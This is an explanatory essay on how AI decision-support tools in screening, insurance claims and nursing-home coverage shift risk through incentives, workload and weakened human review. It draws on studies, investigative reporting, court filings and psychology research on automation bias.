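# How AI decision-support tools shift risk in high-stakes organisations

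## Decision-support tools and the idea of structural risk

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, banks to judge borrowers, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, and armies to sort intelligence about possible targets. Wrong decisions in these high-stakes organisations can deprive people of their lives, liberty or livelihoods, or, in a bank's case, destabilise the financial system. A tool can shift or add to risk even when it works as designed and everyone involved means well. Researchers in AI governance call this structural risk. Most discussion of AI's dangers instead concerns systems that fail or people who abuse them.

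### One scan, two judgements

Breast screening in Germany shows the parts of such a decision clearly. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, where 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a program called Vara MG. The program tagged scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. For scans it scored as highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

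In this case, the radiologist is the reviewer, the person who sees the tool's output and can accept, change or reject it. An override is a decision against the tool's recommendation. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the scans with the program, and the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and overrode the other 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

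A tool can raise a false alarm about a problem that does not exist or miss one that does. The accepted alerts were false alarms for the 337 women whom doctors recalled and found to have no cancer. The program tagged 154,891 scans in this group as normal, but radiologists sent 8,032 of those to the consensus conference, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer.

The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers detect and correct, and those 20 cancers are only its numerator. The denominator also includes every cancer that both the program and the radiologists missed, and these are found months or years later, if at all. It is also hard to tell whether an override was correct, because a woman whose alert the radiologist rejected may never have had the test that would show whether the radiologist was right. A hospital can therefore count its overrides easily and still have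 little idea of its catch rate.

Long follow-up helps reveal which cancers a screening tool missed. A 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. Taken alone, the software missed about 46% of the cancers, compared with 56% for the first human reader, and raised false alarms for 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the reader. The miss rates are high partly because they include cancers that surfaced long after the scan, some of which probably nobody could have seen on it. A scoring tool flags cases that score above a threshold, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. When the evaluators ran the software on live cases at 12 sites, the data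 had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold.

Structural risk is a worry about tools that seem to help, as the German program does. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women. The study was not a randomised trial, and radiologists could choose which scans to read with the program, which skewed the raw comparison. The estimate therefore depends on statistical adjustment, but it held up under many checks.

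### Where advice stops

The radiologists in Germany read every scan, including those tagged "normal", so the program was giving advice. Had its "normal" tag been final, the program would have automated the decision for 59% of the women in the group. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes advice from automation by the human's causal role. The person is a gate if nothing happens until they approve, and a switch if the system goes ahead unless they stop it. A well-known scale of automation treats this as a small difference in degree, with approval at level 5 and a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become. Decision-support tools as defined above all have a mandatory sign-off, so we can infer very little from the definition about how much the person contributes.

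Eisemann and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if radiologists had not read the scans the program tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, and recalls 15% lower, but screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans. The figures would appeal to a screening service short of radiologists. However, they come from readings that had already taken place, so they cannot show how radiologists would perform if they read only the scans the program had not cleared.

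The law does not always accept the formal distinction between a tool that advises and a person who decides, either. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, as Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself constitute an automated decision. A clerk's signature on a loan decision therefore does not necessarily take a lender's process outside the rule.

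A further distinction of theirs concerns how the reviewer reaches a judgement: independently of the system, or through it. The German program did some of each. Its alert came after the radiologist had made up their mind, which keeps the two opinions apart. Its "normal" tag was there from the start, and a radiologist who opens a scan already labelled normal is no longer giving a wholly separate opinion. (Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.)

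The tools discussed so far produce scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes another of this type, which highlights suspect regions in a head scan and gives the probability of a bleed. It also describes a radiologist correcting errors in a report written by an AI system, which is a different task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce prose, such as a summary of a patient's record or an assessment of a benefit claim. While a score can be too high or too low, a summary can leave out an allergy, invent a finding, or get every sentence right and the emphasis wrong, and there is no threshold to adjust afterwards. To find such errors, the reviewer has to go back to the documents that the summary was supposed to save them from reading. Much of that work falls to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the companies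 that sell chatbots disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check the answers. An organisation that wants a catch rate for summaries must decide what counts as an error, then pay someone to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents.

### Loops

Many effects of adopting a tool are circular, and systems researchers describe such effects as reinforcing or balancing loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change. For example, a bus company that is losing passengers cuts its timetable to save money, which drives away more passengers and leads to further cuts. In a balancing loop, a change has effects that counteract it. When one supermarket queue grows long, shoppers join the others, and the long queue gets shorter.

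The supermarket loop works because shoppers can see the queue. The loop would correct nothing if they learned the queue's length two years later. Feedback about tools in high-stakes organisations often comes too late in the same way. Radiologists see the minutes saved on each scan the same day. A missed cancer ought to make them more wary of the "normal" tag, but the news may arrive after several thousand more scans, or reach a different hospital.

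### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk entered the AI debate with *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time mostly divided AI's dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses one unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division limits attention to the last step in a causal chain, the faulty system or the guilty user, and so leads to remedies aimed at that step. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, so railways that ran exactly as planned helped to widen a war that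 few had wanted. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the logic of the example does not depend on the answer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that AI and the situations in which people make decisions influence each other. If AI improved the tracking of missiles and submarines, for example, a nuclear state might doubt that it could strike back after an attack and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They call the plausibility of this scenario an open question.

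The situation can also change what people do with AI, as it did before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

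Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is primarily a perspective on risk, not a third category alongside accident and misuse. Any risk can have structural causes, by which they mean incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harmful things. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help. The paper still has two groupings, which match the two directions of influence. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as the nuclear scenario, where the immediate source of harm need not involve AI.

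*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from a Google DeepMind team that now includes Dafoe, defines structural risks more precisely. It lists them alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend). Structural risks are harms that arise between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. They also build up slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them.

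Decision-support tools appear in several categories on this list. Shah and colleagues classify a loan-scoring tool that disproportionately rejects minority applicants as misalignment, because the flaw is in the model. Their example of a possible mistake is a medical system that has access to the digital record but not to what staff told one another aloud. They warn that the categories overlap and leave gaps. They set structural risks aside because most need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. That leaves structural risks to regulators and the organisations that buy the tools.

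Writers on structural risk have not settled on shared terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that come from widespread deployment, while Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, stresses the rules that shape how people in a system interact. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, as still mostly theoretical. Tools that only advise have been in use for much longer, so there is more evidence to examine.

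### The quarrel over the word

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks the older terms, "accident" and "misuse", do damage. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he was writing about threats to human survival, most of which he regards as structural, as climate change is. He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, when nearly everyone involved is merely somewhat selfish and willing to trade a little of other people's safety for a large personal gain.

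Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to take more care, when incentives will keep pushing them to take less. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, also denied that "accident" excuses anyone, since the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. But Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, such as one in which two countries' AI systems fight a war and wipe out humanity in the crossfire, with neither side a clear villain.

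Clarke, who had tried to clarify the concept with Whittlestone, took the most sceptical view of it. In a comment under their post, Clarke wrote that the scheme now seemed mostly an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke's view was that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all together, and that it is enough to keep these three in mind. Another commenter borrowed a finer scale from law, running from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident. That scale is useful for assigning blame, but it cannot classify a harm to which forty people each contributed something reasonable, because every step describes what a single actor knew or wanted.

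Clarke's doubt is fair as far as labels go, as the Uber crash shows. The crash is the standard example of structural pressure, yet it does not count as structural under DeepMind's test, because one safety control, the brake, would have prevented it. But leaving the brake on would not have removed the pressure on that team, or on the next one, to switch something else off. The test is more useful when applied to a continuing risk than to a single event. Structural risk is then risk that arises from incentives, institutions and interactions, and that correcting one person or one system would not have removed. A risk can be partly structural and partly the result of error or bad faith. Calling a risk structural does not excuse anyone, because the people who set the incentives also made decisions.

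Suppose a screening clinic allows less time for scans that its software tags "normal", because the tag is nearly always right and the waiting list is long. One radiologist keeps reading them slowly, falls behind, and hands the backlog to colleagues who read faster. The software's maker releases a better version, and the clinic shortens the time again. Patients may be no safer than before, even though the radiologist was careful and the software improved.

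## What organisations do with the time a tool saves

The clinic in that example shortened its reading times because it had another use for the minutes. Organisations often buy a tool because they are short of time or money. A welfare office wants to clear a backlog, an insurer wants to process claims more cheaply, and a hospital with too few radiologists wants each of them to read more scans. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* adds reputation and rivalry to these motives. Pilditch describes a fear of missing out that spreads as competitors or prestigious governments adopt a technology. The paper concludes that organisations favour tools that are cheap and easy to use and that seem at least as good as current practice, whether or not they are.

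When a tool helps staff finish each case sooner, the organisation can use the time saved to check the tool's output more carefully or to decide more cases. It can also employ fewer people, sometimes removing the ones who did the checking, as the US military did when it cut its civilian-protection staff.

### A thousand cases a month

Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a month and gets 5% of them wrong, or 50 cases. It buys a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases, or 20 a month. Reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 4 remain. The office then takes on ten times as many cases without hiring anyone. The tool now makes 200 errors a month, and the hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them (the next section explains why catch rates fall), so 160 remain. The office's error rate is now 1.6%, still far below the original 5%, but it makes more than three times as many errors as before it had the tool.

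| Situation | Cases a month | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | n/a | n/a | 50 |
| Tool, careful review | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Tool, hurried review | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Tool, more cases, careful review | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Tool, more cases, hurried review | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The number of errors left after review is the number of cases, times the tool's error rate, times the share of its errors that reviewers miss. Volume rose tenfold and the missed share rose fourfold, from 20% to 80%, so the errors left rose fortyfold, from 4 to 160. Neither change alone would have taken the office past its original 50 errors. Even with no review, it could have decided 2,500 cases before reaching that number. At 10,000 cases, reviewers would have to catch at least 75% of the tool's errors to keep the total from exceeding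 50.

A manager would understandably choose volume. When only 4 errors remain, better checking can prevent at most 4 more, while the same hours could produce thousands of extra decisions. The office's statistics may also encourage this choice. Reviewers used to correct the tool in 1.6% of cases and now correct it in 0.4%, which looks just like an improvement in the tool.

Whether the extra cases are worth taking on depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. If other offices would have decided them without a tool and got 5% wrong, the 10,000 cases would have produced 500 errors, so 160 is a great improvement. If the extra cases are patients whom nobody would have seen, the expansion brings 8,844 more correct decisions and 156 more errors. It then does more good than harm as long as one error does less than about 57 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. That is probably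 true if an error means an unnecessary follow-up appointment, and probably false if it means a wrongful arrest. This calculation assumes that the new cases are no harder than the old ones, and it doesn't account for the benefits and harms falling on different people. The office could also have hired more reviewers and kept the errors down to 40, so the other 120 result from not hiring them.

The balance looks worse when the extra cases are ones that nobody had needed to decide at all.

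### Claims that Cigna used to pay

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, though many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX, which checks the tests and procedures on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. Claims that do not match go to a company doctor, who signs the denials in batches. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

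Having a nurse and a doctor review a claim by hand before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told the reporters that it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills than to review them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. With so little saved on each denial, the denials made financial sense only if reviewing them cost almost nothing. The cost of manual review had therefore protected patients from wrong refusals of small claims.

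Cigna (2023) replied that PXDX is simple code-matching software, not AI, that it speeds up payments to doctors, and that it denies nobody care because the patient has already had the treatment. It added that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it, that its denials amount to less than 1% of all claims, and that doctors in the insurer's network should not pass the bill to the patient. These are fair points about the size of the harm, since an unexpected bill is much less serious than a missed cancer. Muney also argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. But the figures don't measure how many denials were wrong, and the software recommends a decision for a doctor to sign whether or not it counts as AI.

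Cigna argued that automation gives its doctors time for more complex reviews, according to the presenter of a television interview carried by OPB. But a ProPublica follow-up, republished by the campaign group PNHP, reported that the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the advance approval that insurers often require for expensive treatment. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do a good job in that time. Day also said that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said the scores did not track individual doctors, as Managed Healthcare Executive reported. One former employee's account is not enough to settle the question, but four minutes seems short for the complex reviews that automation was supposed to allow time for.

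### How checking wears thin

Cigna's managers weighed the costs and benefits before they added the nerve test. An organisation can also end up with very little checking without anyone deciding to. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured all the ways a workplace could do its job as a field with three edges. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, staff won't put up with the workload beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers avoid financial trouble by asking for more output per person, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways of doing the job. Both tend to move the work towards the third edge, and only a sustained effort on safety moves it back.

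People feel costs and workload every day but usually cannot see the safety boundary until they have crossed it. Rasmussen observed that several layers of protection can hide it further, because a lapse in one layer has no visible effect while another holds. A tool and its reviewer are two such layers. If the tool is right in 98% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything unread will also be right in 98% of cases, so months of good results are very weak evidence that anyone is checking.

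The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why the people involved may not notice the movement. Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the story. Engineers had openly recorded erosion in the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, whereas previously someone would have had to show that it was safe.

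Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which a departure from the standard that causes no accident becomes the new standard, and the next departure starts from there. Suppose an office's guideline allows ten minutes per file. In a busy month reviewers take seven, nothing goes wrong, and next year's staffing plan assumes seven. In the next busy month they take five. This can happen even when everyone involved is competent and sincere, as Vaughan found the people at NASA to be.

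Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found the same dynamics in every sector. Their three cases are *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. An organisation that cuts its checks and never has an accident does not get an inquiry, and some of the checks it dropped may have been useless. Managers cannot use either Rasmussen's model or Vaughan's to identify the useless checks in advance.

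### Within 1% of the prediction

Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people. The government pays insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. A program called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts when that patient will be ready to leave. Its maker, NaviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. UnitedHealth Group also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer.

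NaviHealth's case managers collected a patient's records, ran the program, and recommended either more time or an end to payment. A company doctor then decided. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for the case managers. In 2022 their patients' stays had to come within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 within 1%. The target applied to each manager's patients as a group, so if the program allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for 101. A case manager who won ten extra days for one patient with an infection would have had to get nine of them back from the others. (The two targets may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure included patients who left early and the 2022 document did not mention them.)

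One case manager, who had 27 patients and 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to handle them all properly. Former employees said supervisors challenged staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays and questioned whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

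That doctor was what Baum and Laux call a gate, because no denial could go out without a doctor's approval. But pressure on the case managers reduced the number of requests for extra time that reached the doctor, and a doctor who did not read the files could do little with the rest. Several former employees found the program itself helpful, and one supported it because patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch infections there. They objected to managers turning its estimate into a deadline, a problem that a more accurate program would not have solved.

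UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It said that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The reporters' account draws on the documents and a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. It is good evidence that the target existed, but it cannot show how many decisions the target changed.

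Senate investigators later obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a rare internal record of time saved. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that software that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence had cut six to ten minutes from each review. It also heard that a second tool, a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those for staff to examine, had sped up handling and increased denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee approved the first tool, and the next month it tentatively approved the second.

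UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing-home admissions rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which NaviHealth handled those requests. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed between 2019 and 2022. The timing suggests that a new tool may have contributed to the increases, but an insurer can also raise its denials without one. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it had trained staff how to assess and refuse such requests, and the investigators could not establish how far Humana used predictive technology.

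If the extra denials had come from better evidence, most of them should survive an appeal. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about new findings from the health department's inspector general. The insurer had denied 12.9% of requests for nursing-home admission in June 2024, and it reversed its decision in 99.7% of the appeals. The reversal rate can't be treated as the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The requests also may not have gone through the model that the committee discussed in 2021. Even so, such a high reversal rate is hard to reconcile with careful first reviews.

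Few patients appeal, so appeals are a weak substitute for checking. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed. Nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. Potter, a critic of the industry, also discusses the claim, common on social media, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". He traces it to a lawsuit that treated the share of successful appeals as the program's error rate, which leaves out the denials that nobody appealed.

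Vaughan contrasted her explanation with one in which managers weigh the consequences of breaking a norm and decide to break it. Much of the insurers' conduct looks closer to this kind of calculation. NaviHealth put its target in writing, and CVS shelved a plan to require prior authorisation less often because the change would have reduced its savings too much. Vaughan's own explanation, gradual drift, may better describe what happened to the case managers, for whom a predicted date became a deadline over time.

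### Courts and regulators in late 2026

No trial has tested these allegations. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the company had broken its contract and its duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). A March 2026 order requires UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process (*Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff). Those documents could show how often the predicted date determined the outcome of a case.

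The families want to represent other members too, and they have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court for permission. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families argue that one way to measure the damage is by how much members overpaid, since they paid premiums for a promised process of reviewing claims and got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth had listed 23 defences, and in August 2026 it asked to add another, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Humana and Cigna also face lawsuits, over nH Predict and PXDX respectively. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over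 care denials* that in October 2026 the attorney general of Texas was investigating whether UnitedHealth's denials of care had broken state law, including the law on deceptive trade practices.

Federal rules for 2024 let a Medicare Advantage insurer refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. This rule does not give reviewers more time or fewer cases. The Senate investigators wanted the Medicare agency to collect denial rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and stop predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers. In their July 2026 letter, the two senators complained that the gaps in the data remained. They also asked UnitedHealthcare what it had done since October 2025 to prevent such undue influence on its clinicians.

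### Keeping some of the time for checking

The insurers' documents record faster reviews and more denials, but not how the insurers used the six to ten minutes saved. A hospital or agency could track its own use of the time by recording the cases per reviewer, the minutes per case and the errors in a random sample, starting before it adopts the tool. The sample has to include decisions that nobody appealed. Managers also need to see the total number of errors alongside the error rate, because the rate looked good throughout in the office described above.

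Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver, that they have the authority to stop a launch, and that managers answer safety objections in writing. They draw these recommendations from past disasters and address them to AI developers, but an organisation that uses a tool could apply them to its caseloads. Someone other than the head of claims would then have to approve cutting the time per file from ten minutes to seven.

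Checking costs money, and if each file needs as much attention as before, ten times as many cases need ten times as many hours of review. That could use up everything the tool saved. An office can economise by reserving its slowest reading for the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. It can also take on fewer extra cases. With 5,000 cases a month and a catch rate of 60%, the office would leave 40 errors uncaught each month, fewer than it made before it had the tool, and would still decide five times as many cases as before.

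## Why reviewers stop catching the tool's errors

In the office described above, reviewers caught 80% of the tool's errors when they had time and 20% when they had to hurry. Reviewers also check less when a tool has a good record, so improving a tool can lower the share of its errors they catch.

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation, where computers had taken over much of a crew's routine work. They use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring an automated system less because it has been reliable. They divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot, and errors of omission, such as missing a tumour that the software did not flag.

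*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias and concludes that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and the review concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If so, a course on the risks of AI or a memo telling staff to use their own judgement will not be enough, and those are probably the cheapest remedies an organisation has.

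### Twenty minutes in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine detected malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

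When monitoring was their only task, people were very good at noticing failures, regardless of how reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but when they also had to handle steering and fuel, those tasks took their attention away. A reviewer with a caseload, a telephone and a patient waiting outside faces similar demands on their attention.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people with and without a decision aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it did better. Students are not airline pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to think that expertise would have protected them.

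### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Even a reviewer with perfect concentration might stop checking, because checks take effort and most of them find nothing. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the reviewer's loss from a missed error, and c the cost of checking. The reviewer gains from checking when

p × d × L > c

Suppose d is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 1, with effort and trouble measured in the same unit. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves the reviewer 1.6 units of trouble on average and takes 1 unit of effort. The reviewer therefore checks every case and catches four errors in five, which leaves 0.4% of cases wrong. If the tool's maker then halves its error rate to 1%, a check saves only 0.8 units, so the reviewer stops checking and 1% of cases are wrong, two and a half times as many as before.

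| Tool's error rate | Value of a check | Does checking pay? | Cases left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | Yes | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.6 | Yes | 0.4% |
| 1.3% | 1.04 | Yes | 0.26% |
| 1% | 0.8 | No | 1.0% |
| 0.4% | 0.32 | No | 0.4% |

Checking is no longer worthwhile when the tool's error rate falls below 1.25%. Without checking, the error rate must fall to 0.4% before the output is as good as the checked output of a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases.

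A better tool can lead to more wrong decisions and still reduce the total loss, because the reviewer saves the effort of checking. If the whole harm of an error were 100, the total loss per case would be 1.4 with the worse tool (1 for the check and 0.4 for the remaining errors) and 1 with the better one. But L is only the reviewer's own loss, including any blame, and a patient or defendant usually has far more to lose. If the whole harm is 1,000, the total loss per case is 5 with the worse tool and 10 with the better one. With these numbers, the better tool increases the total loss once the whole harm of an error exceeds about 167.

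The calculation assumes that reviewers know the tool's error rate, see nothing in a case that suggests whether the tool is wrong, and check each case either fully or not at all. It also assumes that every check takes the same effort, works equally well, and never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In practice, reviewers can often tell which cases need a closer look. They also differ in how much they mind effort and error, so an office's catch rate will usually fall gradually as the tool improves.

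Reviewers seldom know a tool's error rate and learn about its errors mainly by catching them. A reviewer who checks less catches fewer errors, may conclude that the tool is better than it is, and then checks even less. Information that could correct this belief often arrives months later.

A heavier caseload raises c, because every minute spent checking delays another file. If c is 2 instead of 1, checking isn't worthwhile even with the tool that is wrong in 2% of cases. If three in four reviewers then stop checking, the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, as it did in the office above.

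Experiments support parts of this. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people also defer to a tool more when its answers are harder to verify.

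Time pressure is a weaker explanation for why reviewers miss the tool's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, while in only 29 did they correct a mistake after seeing correct advice. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make their errors larger.

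### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

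*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for physicians given flawed advice in half their cases. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of each group used it. Because the second group's averages include the cases with good advice, the drop in the flawed-advice cases was presumably about twice as large as the averages show.

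Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. It therefore measures how much worse bad advice is than good advice, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know how each compares with no AI advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians working in dermatology with and without AI help. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then again after seeing an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong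 ones, which is a net benefit if the mistakes are equally serious.

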